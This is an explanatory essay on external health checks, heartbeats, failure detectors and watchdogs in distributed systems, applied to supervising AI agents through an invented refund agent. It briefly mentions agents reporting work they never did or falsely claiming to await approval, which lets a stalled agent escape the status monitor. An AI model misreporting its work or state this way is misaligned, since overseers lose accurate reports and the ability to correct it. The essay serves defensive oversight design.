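# External health checking in distributed systems as a model for supervising AI agents

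## Health checks, AI agents and the question of what carries over

A health check is a test that runs outside a component of a computer system and determines whether to keep using, restart or isolate that component. Operators of large online services depend on health checks because they run many copies of the same program, called instances, on many machines, and at least one instance is usually failing. Nolan (2022) writes in *Why Health Checks are Like Sidewalks* that in the 2000s and before, servers tended to stay up between infrequent software releases. Operators now release software often and constantly create and destroy machines, so without health checks they would keep sending requests to instances that no longer exist.

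The same operators have begun to run AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so that they can call tools and act over many steps. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* that a person can monitor one agent by reading its log, but nobody can monitor many agents that way. Their paper is a draft proposal for a common format in which agents of any make would report their state to a server, and it borrows openly from older methods of monitoring servers.

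### Monitor, rule and controller

Supervision of a service has three parts. A monitor observes the component, a rule turns the observations into a verdict, and a controller acts on the verdict. In small systems one program does all three jobs, which makes them hard to tell apart. Amazon's cloud business recommends a design that separates them, described in Haken's *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing*. Each instance tests itself and writes its status and the time to a shared table. Once a minute, a small watcher program reads the table and applies the rule that an instance has failed if its last entry was "unhealthy" or if it has written nothing for five minutes. The watcher marks that instance as failed, and a separate scaling service replaces it.

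Each part can go wrong while the others work. Nolan notes that if someone deploys a faulty check, the controller may withdraw instances that could have served customers. The action can also be wrong when the check is accurate. If every instance is failing because of a shared fault, replacing them only produces new instances that fail too. The stakes are high because several controllers use the same verdict: load balancers (programs that spread requests over the instances), alerts to staff, and the system that decides whether a new release should go ahead.

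### Liveness, readiness and startup

Most modern checks ask one of three things. A liveness check asks whether the component is running and able to respond at all. A readiness check asks whether it can take on work now, given what it depends on. A startup check asks whether it has finished starting. The names come from Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system that runs programs in containers (sealed packages holding a program and what it needs) across many machines. On each machine a program called the kubelet starts the containers and checks them. An operator sets the checks in a file such as this one, for an imaginary web shop:

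```yaml
containers:
- name: shop
  image: example/shop:1.4
  startupProbe:
    httpGet: {path: /alive, port: 8000}
    periodSeconds: 10
    failureThreshold: 30
  livenessProbe:
    httpGet: {path: /alive, port: 8000}
    periodSeconds: 10
    timeoutSeconds: 2
    failureThreshold: 3
  readinessProbe:
    httpGet: {path: /ready, port: 8000}
    periodSeconds: 5
    failureThreshold: 2
```

The first three lines name the container and the program inside it. Under `startupProbe`, the kubelet sends a web request to `/alive` every 10 seconds and kills the container after 30 failures in a row, so the shop has about 30 × 10 = 300 seconds to start. The other two checks do not run until one of those requests succeeds.

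`livenessProbe` then takes over at the same address with tighter limits. The kubelet waits up to 2 seconds for each answer and restarts the container after three failures in a row. If the shop hangs, the third check fails 22 to 32 seconds later: up to 10 seconds until the next check, 20 more until the third, and 2 for the last time-out. `readinessProbe` checks a different address, `/ready`, every 5 seconds. After two failures, Kubernetes stops sending customers' requests to the container but leaves it running and keeps checking. It resumes sending requests after one success.

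Restarting a program and holding back its traffic are remedies for different conditions. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* justifies restarts on the ground that many long-running programs end up in broken states that only a restart can clear. In *Health checks in ASP.NET Core*, a guide to Microsoft's framework for web programs, Condron and Gutsch give the example of a program that is still downloading a large configuration file. That program can retry the download without a restart, so the operator should hold back traffic and let it run.

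These checks test very little. According to Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes*, a check made by web request succeeds if the reply's three-digit status code is from 200 to 399, whatever else the reply contains. If the reply redirects the kubelet to a different host, the kubelet does not follow the redirect and records a success with a warning. Microsoft's framework can report a program as healthy, degraded or unhealthy, but by default it sends code 200 for both healthy and degraded, so a Kubernetes probe cannot tell the two apart unless the operator changes the setting. The liveness address in Condron and Gutsch's example runs no tests, so a reply shows only that the program can respond, which is all that liveness means.

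### Pull and push, shallow and deep

Kubernetes uses a pull design, in which the monitor sends a probe and waits for the answer. In a push design, the component sends a heartbeat, a message at a fixed interval, and its absence signals failure. Gosmar and colleagues give several reasons for preferring push with agents. They point out that a crashed agent cannot answer a question, but an unanswered probe is as good a sign of a crash as a missing heartbeat. Their point about traffic is stronger. If every observer polls every agent, 50 agents and 4 dashboards need 200 exchanges a round. With a central server, the agents send 50 reports and the dashboards receive 4 summaries. Nolan has seen the same multiplication in ordinary services, where health checks sometimes take up a double-digit percentage of a service's resources. Polling also misses whatever happens between two polls, and an agent can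 enter and leave a state within seconds.

Checks also differ in depth. What Haken calls a shallow check tests only the machine itself, such as whether critical processes are running and the file system works. A deep check also tests the instance's dependencies, for example by querying its database. With shallow checks alone, every instance can pass while customers receive errors because the database is unreachable. This is a form of gray failure, in which users experience a failure while the monitor reports the component healthy. Deep checks catch the lost database, but a brief database fault makes every instance fail its check at once, and a controller that replaces failed instances will then destroy a fleet of healthy machines. Haken therefore advises operators to use deep checks to steer traffic but never to trigger replacement. Kubernetes guidance is similar: tests of back-end services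 belong in the readiness check, not the liveness check.

### Fault models

A fault model is an assumption about what a failed component may do. Four matter here, listed in order of increasing difficulty and defined as in *Fault Tolerance*, a set of university lecture notes (Kuz and Heiser, 2020). In a crash, the component works correctly until it halts. In an omission, it fails to receive or answer some messages. In a timing failure, it answers outside the permitted interval, usually too late. In an arbitrary or Byzantine failure, it may give any answer at any time, including a wrong answer that looks right.

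*Failure modes in distributed systems* (Videla, 2013) explains that the harder failure models include the easier ones. An omission is a reply that is infinitely late, and a crash is an omission that never ends, so a system that copes with slow components also copes with dead ones. Videla also separates timing failures from value failures, the distinction that matters most for a monitor. A monitor needs only a clock to detect a crash, an omission or a slow reply, but to detect a wrong value it needs some information about the right one.

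A receiver can use a timeout to conclude that a message was never sent only if it knows the longest time a message can take. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) states this assumption. Let μ be the longest time a working component needs to produce and deliver a message, and τ the largest difference between any two clocks. A message that the sender should begin to produce at time T must arrive by T + μ + τ on the receiver's clock. If it has not, the receiver can conclude that nobody sent it.

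Lamport and colleagues mainly studied the Byzantine case, which they presented as a story about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Suppose there is a commander with two lieutenants. The first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant tells him the commander said "retreat". One of the two is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot work out which. Lamport and colleagues proved that with unsigned messages, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so tolerating m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. The model covers random malfunctions as well as deliberate hostility.

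The usual engineering defence against wrong values is to have several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote. This assumes that working processors produce the same output from the same input, which is not true of agents. Steinder and Franke (2026) observe in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that identical inputs to an agent produce a range of behaviours, so two agents can disagree when neither has malfunctioned. Voting may still help with agents, but a dissenting vote is much weaker evidence of a fault.

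Protection against Byzantine faults is expensive, and Lamport and colleagues noted that engineers often avoid the expense by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". Ordinary health checks make the same assumption. They were built mainly to detect crashes, though their time-outs also catch many omissions and slow replies, provided that the delay affects the check itself. Some operators write checks that run a sample computation and compare the answer with a known one, but the standard probe relies on the component's own report of its condition.

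### The parts of an AI agent

An agent is built around a model. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains, the model has no memory between calls and no loop, and it answers one prompt and stops. It can request a tool, but other software, called the harness, has to carry out the request. Anthropic, for example, calls its coding product Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it.

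In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) proposes four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model tools to perceive and change something outside itself. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context, the limited text the model can take in at once. It must also have at least one control, such as a spending limit or a test of the result, that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

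In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a context from the instructions, the task and the record of earlier steps, and sends it to the model. The model returns text that contains either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a database query. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The context serves as memory for the length of the run, and the harness can fetch notes from stores outside the model in later runs.

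Much of this is ordinary software that an outside monitor can treat as such. The harness is a process that a liveness probe can reach. The tools are often remote services, and through them agents inherit failure modes that operators of distributed systems already know, according to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of agents whose tools fail. But Gosmar and colleagues list conditions that a liveness probe cannot detect. The agent may be correctly waiting for a person's approval, or the model provider may have limited its rate of calls while the agent's own process runs without fault.

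For those conditions, a monitor needs the harness's records. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a harness that keeps an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result, from which an operator can reconstruct a whole run. But a full log is not easy to interpret. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) injected ten types of fault into five agent systems and collected 275 traces, including some from runs without a fault. Each trace recorded the timing, inputs, outputs and status of every step. Language models had low accuracy when asked to identify and locate the fault from a trace.

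The log shows what text went into the model and what came out, but not the computation in between. It shows which note the harness fetched from memory, but it may not show that the note is out of date. Steinder and Franke describe a stale record that an agent reads at step 3 and that causes a visible failure only at step 18. A supervisor should also distinguish the harness's record that a tool ran and what it returned from the model's claim that the job is finished, which is only more output. To learn what happened in the world, a monitor can check the system on which the agent acted, such as a bank ledger or a database, without going through the agent.

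### A refund agent

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. For each request, the harness starts a run and gives the model tools to look up the order, read the refund policy, pay money back and write to the customer. Notes about customers carry over from one run to the next. The agent gets 95% of the requests right, meaning that it pays what the policy requires to the person who is owed it, or refuses when the policy calls for refusal. It gets the other 50 wrong each day. The shop's staff do not know the 95% figure and would have to estimate it. Status codes would not help them, because the payment service returns the same code for a refund of the wrong amount as for a correct one.

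Whoever supervises this agent has six questions to answer:

1. Is it running? The harness may have crashed overnight with 300 requests in the queue.
2. Is it advancing? A run can be alive and be looking up the same order for the fortieth time.
3. Can it work? It needs the model, the order database, the payment service and usable notes.
4. Did it do the task? The customer should have the right sum, whatever the agent's closing message says.
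5. Is it getting worse? Sixty errors on Tuesday after fifty on Monday may be chance.
6. What should the shop do? A restart does not bring back money that the agent has already paid out.

An agent can pass every operational check and still do the wrong task, or report work it never did. How much of external health checking carries over to supervising AI agents, and what do operators have to add?

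## Detecting an agent that has stopped or is stuck

The shop with the refund agent first wants to know whether the agent is running. A monitor on another machine can check this only through messages from the agent. If they stop arriving, the agent may have crashed or be running slowly, or the network may have lost or delayed the messages.

### Crashed or slow

Lamport and colleagues' rule for concluding that nobody sent a message depends on knowing the longest time a message can take. Theorists call a system asynchronous if it has no limit on how long a message takes, how far clocks drift, or how long a program takes to complete a step. In an asynchronous system, a program's silence never proves that it has crashed, however long it lasts. In 1985 computer scientists proved that no deterministic method can guarantee agreement among programs in such a system if even one of them may crash. Chandra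 and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace that result to the difficulty of telling whether a program has crashed or is only "very slow".

Chandra and Toueg got around this problem by adding a failure detector, a component that may make mistakes. It keeps a list of programs it suspects of having crashed, and it can add a running program by mistake and remove it later. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every program that crashes, and accuracy limits its mistakes about programs that are still running. A detector can be complete by always suspecting every program, or accurate by never suspecting any, but having both properties is hard. Chandra and Toueg showed that programs can reach agreement with weak forms of both. If most programs keep working, it is enough that some working program eventually suspects each crashed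 one permanently, and that at least one working program is eventually never suspected again.

No algorithm can guarantee even that much in a fully asynchronous system, but in practice a timeout comes close. Every program sends heartbeats, and if a listener waits too long for one, it suspects that the sender has failed. If the heartbeat arrives later, the listener withdraws the suspicion and lengthens its timeout for that sender.

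In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a bad detector may prevent a decision forever, but it can never make two programs decide differently. Agents do not get this guarantee automatically. If the shop mistakes a slow refund run for a dead one and starts another, both may pay the customer. An older system called Isis made false suspicions true by forcing the suspected program to crash. The shop could likewise kill the old run before starting a new one, although that would not undo a payment already made.

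### Choosing a timeout

In *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors* (2000), Chen, Toueg and Aguilera proposed measures for comparing detectors. Detection time is the time from a crash until the detector starts to suspect the program permanently. The mistake rate is how often the detector begins to suspect a running program, and the mistake duration is how long each false suspicion lasts. Detectors with the same overall accuracy can differ in both mistake rate and mistake duration. For example, if one detector alternates between 12 seconds of trust and 4 of false suspicion, and another between 3 seconds and 1, both are right 75% of the time, but the second makes four times as many mistakes. If every mistake wakes an engineer or restarts an agent, the mistake rate matters most.

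The Agent Status Protocol, the draft by Gosmar and colleagues, uses a plain timeout. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds, and any other message it sends about itself also counts as a heartbeat. If the server receives no heartbeat for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". It continues to display the agent's last known task but labels it stale, because the agent may no longer be working on it.

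With a 10-second heartbeat interval, the server allows 25 seconds of silence. A crash goes unnoticed for between 15 seconds, if it happens just before the next heartbeat, and 25 seconds, if it happens just after one. One lost heartbeat leaves a 20-second gap, which is within the limit with 5 seconds to spare for delays. Two lost in a row leave a 30-second gap and cause a false alarm.

An agent sends 86,400 / 10 = 8,640 heartbeats a day. If the network loses 1% of them independently, it loses two in a row about 8,640 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.86 times a day. The same arithmetic gives the price of other limits:

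| Silence allowed | Losses in a row that cause a false alarm | False alarms per agent | False alarms for 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 s (1.5 intervals) | 1 | 86 a day | 8,640 a day |
| 25 s (2.5 intervals) | 2 | 0.86 a day | 86 a day |
| 35 s (3.5 intervals) | 3 | one in 116 days | 0.86 a day |
| 45 s (4.5 intervals) | 4 | one in 32 years | one in 116 days |

The first row is below the protocol's minimum of 2 intervals. Moving from the second row to the third delays detection by 10 seconds and removes 99% of the false alarms. An operator whose agents work for minutes at a time should usually accept the delay, because ten seconds is a small part of a run and staff would learn to ignore alarms if 86 a day were false.

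A timer that starts when a heartbeat arrives also makes detection time depend on message delay. If the last heartbeat before a crash took d seconds to arrive, the monitor starts counting d seconds late, so the worst-case detection time is the timeout plus the longest message delay. This hardly matters when heartbeats take milliseconds to arrive, but it does when delays approach the length of the interval between heartbeats. Chen and colleagues instead base the deadlines on when the agent sends its heartbeats. The agent sends heartbeat i at time σᵢ, every η seconds, and the monitor sets a deadline τᵢ = σᵢ + δ. From τᵢ until the next deadline, the monitor trusts the agent only if heartbeat i or a later one has arrived. With η = 10 and δ = 15, the monitor detects every crash within 25 seconds, however late the last heartbeat was. The basic version needs synchronised clocks.

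The table's weakest assumption is that the network loses heartbeats independently. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) reports a test that sent about ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The network lost 23,191 of 5,845,712 heartbeats, or 0.4%. These losses fell into 814 gaps, the longest of which was 1,093 heartbeats, or almost two minutes. Independent losses would have produced roughly 23,000 gaps, nearly all of a single heartbeat.

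Five of those gaps lasted more than 50 seconds. With 10-second heartbeats and a 35-second limit, a monitor on that link would have raised at least five false alarms in the week. If losses were independent at 0.4%, it would raise one about every five years. The test used a transmission method that does not resend lost data. The Agent Status Protocol uses ordinary web requests, which resend it, so many short gaps would become small delays. A two-minute outage would still look like a crash, probably of many agents at once. An operator who sees forty agents stop sending heartbeats at the same time should check the network first.

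### Suspicion by degrees

A fixed timeout has to suit both the network and every use of the verdict. Hayashibara and colleagues separated these by having the detector output a level of suspicion, which each application compares with its own threshold. They call the level φ (phi) and define it as

φ(t) = −log₁₀ P(t),

where t is the time since the last heartbeat and P(t) is the probability that the next one comes later than t. To estimate P, the detector keeps the arrival times of recent heartbeats, 1,000 of them in most of the tests, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the intervals. It then assumes that intervals follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Akka's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for distributed programs, uses the same formula with a threshold that the operator can set.

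If heartbeats arrive every 10 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 1 second, φ reaches 1 after 11.3 seconds of silence, 2 after 12.3 and 3 after 13.1. If the network becomes erratic and the standard deviation grows to 4 seconds, φ takes 15.1, 19.3 and 22.4 seconds to reach the same levels, without the operator having to change anything.

Hayashibara and colleagues describe a program that hands out jobs to workers. As φ rises for a silent worker, the program first stops giving it new jobs, then reassigns its unfinished jobs, and finally removes it. This staged response suits agents well because holding back new work is harmless if the suspicion is wrong, while repeating unfinished work can waste a lot of time and computation.

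In principle, a threshold of 1 gives a 10% chance of a mistake, 2 gives 1% and 3 gives 0.1%. These chances apply to each heartbeat, so with 8,640 heartbeats a day, a threshold of 3 still produces about nine false suspicions. The bell curve also handles lost heartbeats badly. If 1% go missing in the example above, the standard deviation of the intervals rises to about 1.4 seconds. A 20-second gap then gives a φ of about 12, which means a probability of about one in a trillion, although such a gap occurs about once in every hundred heartbeats.

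The week-long test showed the same effect. The mistake rate dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 8 to 12, because a single lost heartbeat no longer caused a suspicion. An operator should therefore choose the threshold by replaying recorded heartbeats and counting the mistakes. Tuned that way, φ did about as well as the adaptive detector of Chen and colleagues on the same recordings. Its advantage is that several applications can share it.

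### Heartbeats from a program that does no work

The developers of Cassandra, a widely used database, adopted a detector of this kind but concluded that it could do little about partial failures, in which a program loses some of its functions and keeps the rest. *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2020) examines 100 such failures in Cassandra and four other large systems. In 48 of them, some function was stuck while the part of the program that sends heartbeats could still respond on time. Developers took a median of six days and five hours to diagnose a failure, partly because the symptoms misled them.

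Engineers of embedded systems have long used watchdog timers to recover from hangs. A watchdog timer counts down and resets the computer when it reaches zero. The software has to keep setting the timer back to its starting value, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. If the software hangs, it stops doing this and the timer reaches zero.

The main loop of a program should kick the watchdog timer. Many programmers instead use a timer interrupt, a small routine that the hardware runs at fixed intervals whatever the main program is doing. Koopman (2010) warns in *Top Two Mistakes with Watchdog Timers* that the interrupt can then keep kicking the watchdog after the main program has hung.

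If a program has several tasks, a kick from one is no evidence that the others are running. A later post on the same blog, *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014), advises having each task set a flag when it finishes a round and kicking the watchdog only when all the flags are set. Tasks should not check their own timing, because a bug in that check could hide the failure the watchdog is meant to catch. The timeout should be close to the period of the slowest task. A watchdog set at 800 milliseconds does not detect a delay in a task due every 5 milliseconds until the task is 795 milliseconds late.

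A time limit inside the watched program can't replace an external check, because it stops working if the program hangs. Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes how this happened to Clementine, a spacecraft that had spent two months mapping the moon in 1994 when its processor apparently hung with one or more thrusters firing. Its designers had foreseen runaway thrusters, but they put the limit on firing time in the software that hung. They had left the processor's built-in watchdog unused, over the objections of the lead software designer. Controllers spent 20 minutes sending software resets before a hardware reset worked, and by then the craft was spinning at 80 revolutions a minute with almost no fuel. The team later said that a simple watchdog might not have caught this failure either.

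The same choice arises in an agent's harness. A programmer can start a separate thread (a part of the program that runs alongside the rest) to send heartbeats, but that thread will keep reporting that the agent is healthy even after the main loop has hung. Gosmar and colleagues recommend sending heartbeats from the main loop. However, a harness may wait minutes for a model's answer, and a loop that stops to wait will miss heartbeats due every 10 seconds and look dead.

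An agent could keep sending health messages while it waits for a model's answer by using an event loop, which can wait for several things at once and wake up in between. The manual page *sd_event_set_watchdog(3)* for systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux machines, describes an event loop that wakes at regular intervals to send watchdog messages. In an agent, such messages would show that the loop is still running, but not that the model will ever answer.

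### Watchdogs that imitate the work

Lou and colleagues instead had the watchdog attempt the operations that might get stuck. Their tool, OmegaGen, generates such a watchdog automatically from a program's source code. It finds the loops that run for as long as the program does and keeps only the operations in them that depend on outside conditions, such as writing to a disk or waiting for a lock. Sorting a list, for instance, gives the same result in production as in testing, so there is little point in checking it repeatedly.

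The tool packs the remaining operations into small checks that run alongside the main program on copies of its current data. Where the program would write to a file, the check writes to a test file in the same directory, so it is exposed to the same disk faults without damaging anything. If a check takes longer than 4 seconds or produces an error, the watchdog reports a failure and identifies the operation.

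Lou and colleagues reproduced 22 real partial failures in six systems. The watchdogs that OmegaGen generated detected 20 of them, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. The best conventional detector caught 11, and all the conventional ones together caught 14. In one case, a network fault blocked ZooKeeper, a service that other programs use to coordinate, while it was copying its data to another machine. ZooKeeper was holding a lock that every update needed, so updates stopped. OmegaGen's check detected the fault in 4.3 seconds.

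The watchdogs reduced the systems' throughput by 5.0% to 6.6%. They raised no false alarms in steady running, but under heavy load or injected errors, up to 1.2% of checks raised one. Confirming each alarm with a second check, which developers had to write partly by hand, cut that rate to at most 0.07%.

An operator could similarly check that an agent's tools work by having the harness imitate parts of the agent's job, such as making a short model call and looking up a test order. OmegaGen extracts the risky operations from a program's source code, which can't be done for an agent because its model chooses each operation during the run. OmegaGen was also generally ineffective against silent failures, in which a program returns a wrong result without any error. These were 15 of the 100 cases that Lou and colleagues studied.

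### A counter for progress

Gosmar and colleagues deal with the stuck agent more cheaply, by adding a counter to the heartbeat. For the refund agent a heartbeat could look like this, with a few required fields left out:

```json
{
  "type": "heartbeat",
  "agentId": "urn:agent:shop:refunds",
  "lifecycle": "busy",
  "health": "healthy",
  "progressSeq": 412,
  "activity": "tool-call",
  "ts": "2026-12-01T10:00:10Z"
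}
```

The agent must increase `progressSeq` whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. At registration, it declares how many seconds may pass without an increase. If the counter does not increase within that time while the agent has a task in progress, the server replaces the agent's self-reported "healthy" status with "stalled". The agent may not set or clear the "stalled" status. The server clears it at the first heartbeat with a higher count.

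Suppose the refund agent declares a limit of 120 seconds and the payment service stops answering at 10:00:00. The harness keeps waiting for an answer. Its heartbeats still arrive every 10 seconds, so the silence rule doesn't apply, but each carries the same number, 412. At about 10:02:00 the server marks the agent "stalled", and the staff can see from the `activity` field that it is stuck in a tool call.

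The limit has to exceed the agent's longest normal step. If the model sometimes needs three minutes for a difficult case, a limit of 120 seconds will raise false alarms. Gosmar and colleagues therefore want operators to set the limit for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, since an agent that makes images takes far longer per step than one that writes text.

An agent may stop for a good reason, such as waiting for a manager to approve a refund above a certain amount. The protocol treats a task that has stopped progressing as stalled only if its state is "working" or "retrying". It exempts tasks that are waiting for input or approval, waiting in a queue, or waiting for another agent to do delegated work. An ordinary watchdog timer has no such exemption, so it would reset an agent that was waiting for approval.

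The exemption for waiting tasks can hide a stalled agent, because the agent normally reports the state of its own tasks. An agent that wrongly reports that it is awaiting approval can stay idle indefinitely. Two agents that have each passed work to the other can also wait forever without either counting as stalled. An agent may declare a maximum duration when it starts a task, and the server can apply that limit to any task that is still open. The limit would end both kinds of wait, but it would also end the legitimate wait of a task that needs approval on a Friday evening. An operator has to choose between this single limit and separate limits for each kind of wait, with a reminder to the manager before any task is stopped.

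All these rules are optional and come from a first draft. Gosmar and colleagues list a reference implementation and trials with independent users as future work, and give no figures on how many stalls the counter would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

### Steps that lead nowhere

The counter records completed steps, whether or not they are useful. If the refund agent looks up the same order forty times, it completes forty tool calls and about as many model calls. `progressSeq` rises by about eighty, so the agent appears busy and healthy to the server. According to Gosmar and colleagues, a looping agent can consume its budget for minutes before anyone notices, though they do not say how often this happens. They also cite Cemri and others (2025), who found that many failures in multi-agent systems came from agents not properly verifying or ending tasks.

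Ganssle describes "window" watchdogs, which reset the computer if the kicks come too slowly or too fast, since a malfunctioning program rarely kicks at the right rate. A supervisor could likewise limit how fast an agent's counter rises. That would catch an agent that repeats a quick lookup, but not one that repeats itself at a normal pace. Ganssle also advises kicking the watchdog only after the program has done several unrelated things correctly and in the right order. For refunds, the harness could count only the agent's milestones: finding the order, reading the policy, and paying or refusing the refund. Forty lookups of one order would then count once. Someone has to define the milestones for each kind of task, which is feasible for refunds but much harder for open-ended research.

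A harness can also look for repetition directly, because it sees every tool call and every result. The following Python function is a minimal version:

```python
import json
from collections import Counter

seen = Counter()          # start a new one for each run

def is_looping(tool, args, result, limit=3):
    key = json.dumps([tool, args, result], sort_keys=True)
    seen[key] += 1
    return seen[key] > limit
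```

The harness calls `is_looping` after each tool call. The function combines the tool's name, inputs and result into one string and counts how often that string has occurred in the run. At the fourth occurrence it returns `True`, which would stop the refund agent at the fourth lookup instead of the fortieth. Because it counts over the whole run, it also catches an agent that alternates between two calls.

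The key should include the result because an agent sometimes needs to repeat a call, for example to check a payment until its status changes from "pending" to "paid". The function would still stop that agent if the status stayed at "pending" for four checks, so the operator needs a higher limit for tools that agents use for waiting. The function also misses loops in which the calls or results vary slightly. If each result contains the current time, or the agent words its search a little differently every time, no two keys match. A looser comparison would catch more loops but also stop more useful work, so it again trades accuracy for completeness.

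### Limits on time, tokens and cost

No test for repetition catches every fruitless run, so a supervisor also needs limits that apply whether or not it recognises one. Steinder and Franke point out that nobody knows the length or cost of an agent's loop in advance, because both depend on the model's output at each step. They conclude that the platform underneath the agent has to set the limits.

The cost of a run grows faster than its number of turns, because providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and the harness sends the model a longer record each turn. Suppose the refund agent starts with 3,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 500. Over n turns, the model reads 3,000n + 500n(n − 1)/2 tokens. That is 38,000 tokens for a normal run of 8 turns and 510,000 for a looping run of 40. The looping run has five times as many turns but reads more than thirteen times as many tokens,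 although discounts for repeated text can reduce the difference in cost.

Choosing a turn limit is like choosing a timeout. Suppose 1% of the shop's healthy runs need more than 20 turns. A limit of 20 would stop 10 healthy runs a day out of 1,000, some of them perhaps between paying the customer and recording the payment. It would end each looping run at 155,000 tokens. A limit of 40 would let each loop use another 355,000 tokens, but nearly all the healthy runs would finish. If loops are rare, the higher limit is better, and the shop can add a warning at 20 turns, similar to the staged responses to φ.

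A limit on turns does not stop a single step that never ends, so the shop also needs a time limit. A cost limit is useful when agents share an account, because one looping agent can use up the allowance of all the rest. Gosmar and colleagues count token budgets and providers' quotas among the shared resources that operators have to watch. Their protocol has a state called "quota-exhausted" and optional fields for tokens and cost, but it only reports these figures, so something else has to enforce the limit.

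Clementine suggests where to enforce the limit. A limit in the harness holds even if the model ignores its instructions, but it fails if the harness hangs. A hung harness makes no more model calls, but work it started elsewhere, such as a large computation on rented machines, may continue. The limit on that spending should be enforced by the provider or by a separate program that can stop the work.

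### Agents that run only on demand

Heartbeats require a program that stays running, but many agents run only while handling a single request. Between requests, no process is running to send a heartbeat, and several short-lived copies may serve as the same agent. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that a persistent component, such as the hosting platform, report on the agent's behalf.

The monitor then needs a threshold for how long a gap between runs is suspicious. The shop's 1,000 requests a day come 86 seconds apart on average, so 25 seconds without a run is normal. If requests arrive at random and at a steady rate, the chance of a gap longer than 10 minutes is e^(−600/86.4), or about 0.001, which corresponds to a φ of 3. But fewer requests arrive at night, so a quiet night would set off a false alarm. The age of the oldest waiting request is a better signal, because it grows only while a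 request remains unhandled.

Customers and other agents may also want to know whether an agent works before they send it a request. *Agent Health State* (Liang, 2026) proposes a standard web address where any agent would publish its condition. It is an individual's draft, submitted in June 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF has not endorsed it, and this first version expires on 7 December 2026. Liang reports that of 181,666 agents with public addresses, only 2,201 (1.2%) returned a valid response.

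Under the draft, an agent is "healthy" if at least 95% of requests got a response without an error, "degraded" from 50% up to 95%, and "unhealthy" below that. The draft recommends calculating this over 24 hours and says clients should check no more than once every five minutes. If every refund request began to fail while the health page stayed up, and requests arrived evenly, the agent would remain "healthy" for 72 minutes, until 5% of the day's requests had failed. The draft may help a client choose among unfamiliar agents, but a supervisor needs a faster signal. A refund of the wrong amount also counts towards the 95% if it returns no error, and the draft warns clients not to treat "healthy" as proof that an agent is trustworthy.

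## Checking that an agent's model, tools and memory are fit for work

An agent can be running and making progress but unable to finish its job. If the payment service is down, the refund agent can still look up orders and read the policy, but it can't pay anyone. Readiness checks test a component's dependencies to find this kind of problem.

### When one fault condemns every server

Haken warned that with deep checks, one database fault can make a controller replace a whole fleet of working servers. Cloudsoft, a software company, describes an application where this happened repeatedly. Under heavy load, the database became so slow that the servers' health checks timed out. The load balancer stopped using the servers, and the scaling service replaced them. With no servers sending queries, the database recovered, the checks passed, the load came back and the cycle started again. Each outage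 lasted a few minutes, but the alarm went off only after 15 minutes of downtime, so it never alerted anyone.

Cui's *Amazon Builders' Library in Focus #6* summarises Amazon's guidance in *Implementing health checks*, an article by the engineer David Yanacek. The article lists liveness checks, local checks (which Haken calls shallow), dependency checks (which he calls deep) and anomaly detection, which compares one server's errors and delays with those of the others. The comparison works only if the servers all do roughly the same job on similar machines.

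Ideally, a dependency check catches faults that affect one server, such as expired credentials. But it can turn a "soft" dependency, which the service needs only sometimes, into a hard one. The payment service is a soft dependency of the refund agent, because the agent can refuse a refund without it. If the shop stops the agent whenever the payment service is down, it delays refusals too. It would do better to let runs start and hold only those that reach the payment step.

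### Failing open

Amazon's general rule, called failing open, is that automation should stop sending traffic to a single bad server but keep using the fleet if every server appears to be failing. Amazon's Route 53 service, which directs users to an application's addresses, follows this rule. If every address fails its check, Route 53 returns one anyway, since an application can fail its checks and still respond to users.

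Waiting until every server fails its health check before ignoring the checks can be too late. Suppose ten servers share 1,000 requests a second and each can handle 130. If three fail their checks, the other seven get 143 each, become overloaded and start to fail too. Nolan calls this the "laser of death", because the load balancer concentrates traffic on the servers that are still passing. The load balancer Envoy has a "panic threshold" to prevent such cascades. According to Nolan, when the share of healthy servers drops below the threshold, Envoy ignores the checks and spreads requests over all the servers. With a threshold of 80%, each of the ten servers would go back to 100 requests a second. If the three really were down, 30% of requests would fail, but the other seven servers would keep working.

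According to Cui, Amazon lets systems fail open but is wary of doing so, because this behavior is hard to test and can't distinguish a real fleet-wide failure from a false alarm. Where a system lacks this protection, Amazon puts only liveness and local checks on the load balancer. Dependencies are tested by a separate monitoring system, which stops acting and alerts a person at set thresholds. Haken suggests letting the program that removes servers terminate one a minute and alert staff if it tries to remove more. At that rate, a faulty check would take an hour to terminate 60 servers, which gives someone time to intervene.

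Failing open is riskier with agents than with web servers. A web server that can't reach its database usually returns an error, but an agent may carry on without the data and refuse a valid refund, or pay a refund based on an old note. The shop should decide whether to fail open for each dependency. It can fail open on the model provider, because a failed model call does nothing. It should fail closed on the order database and let requests wait, which delays about 42 refunds for each hour of closure.

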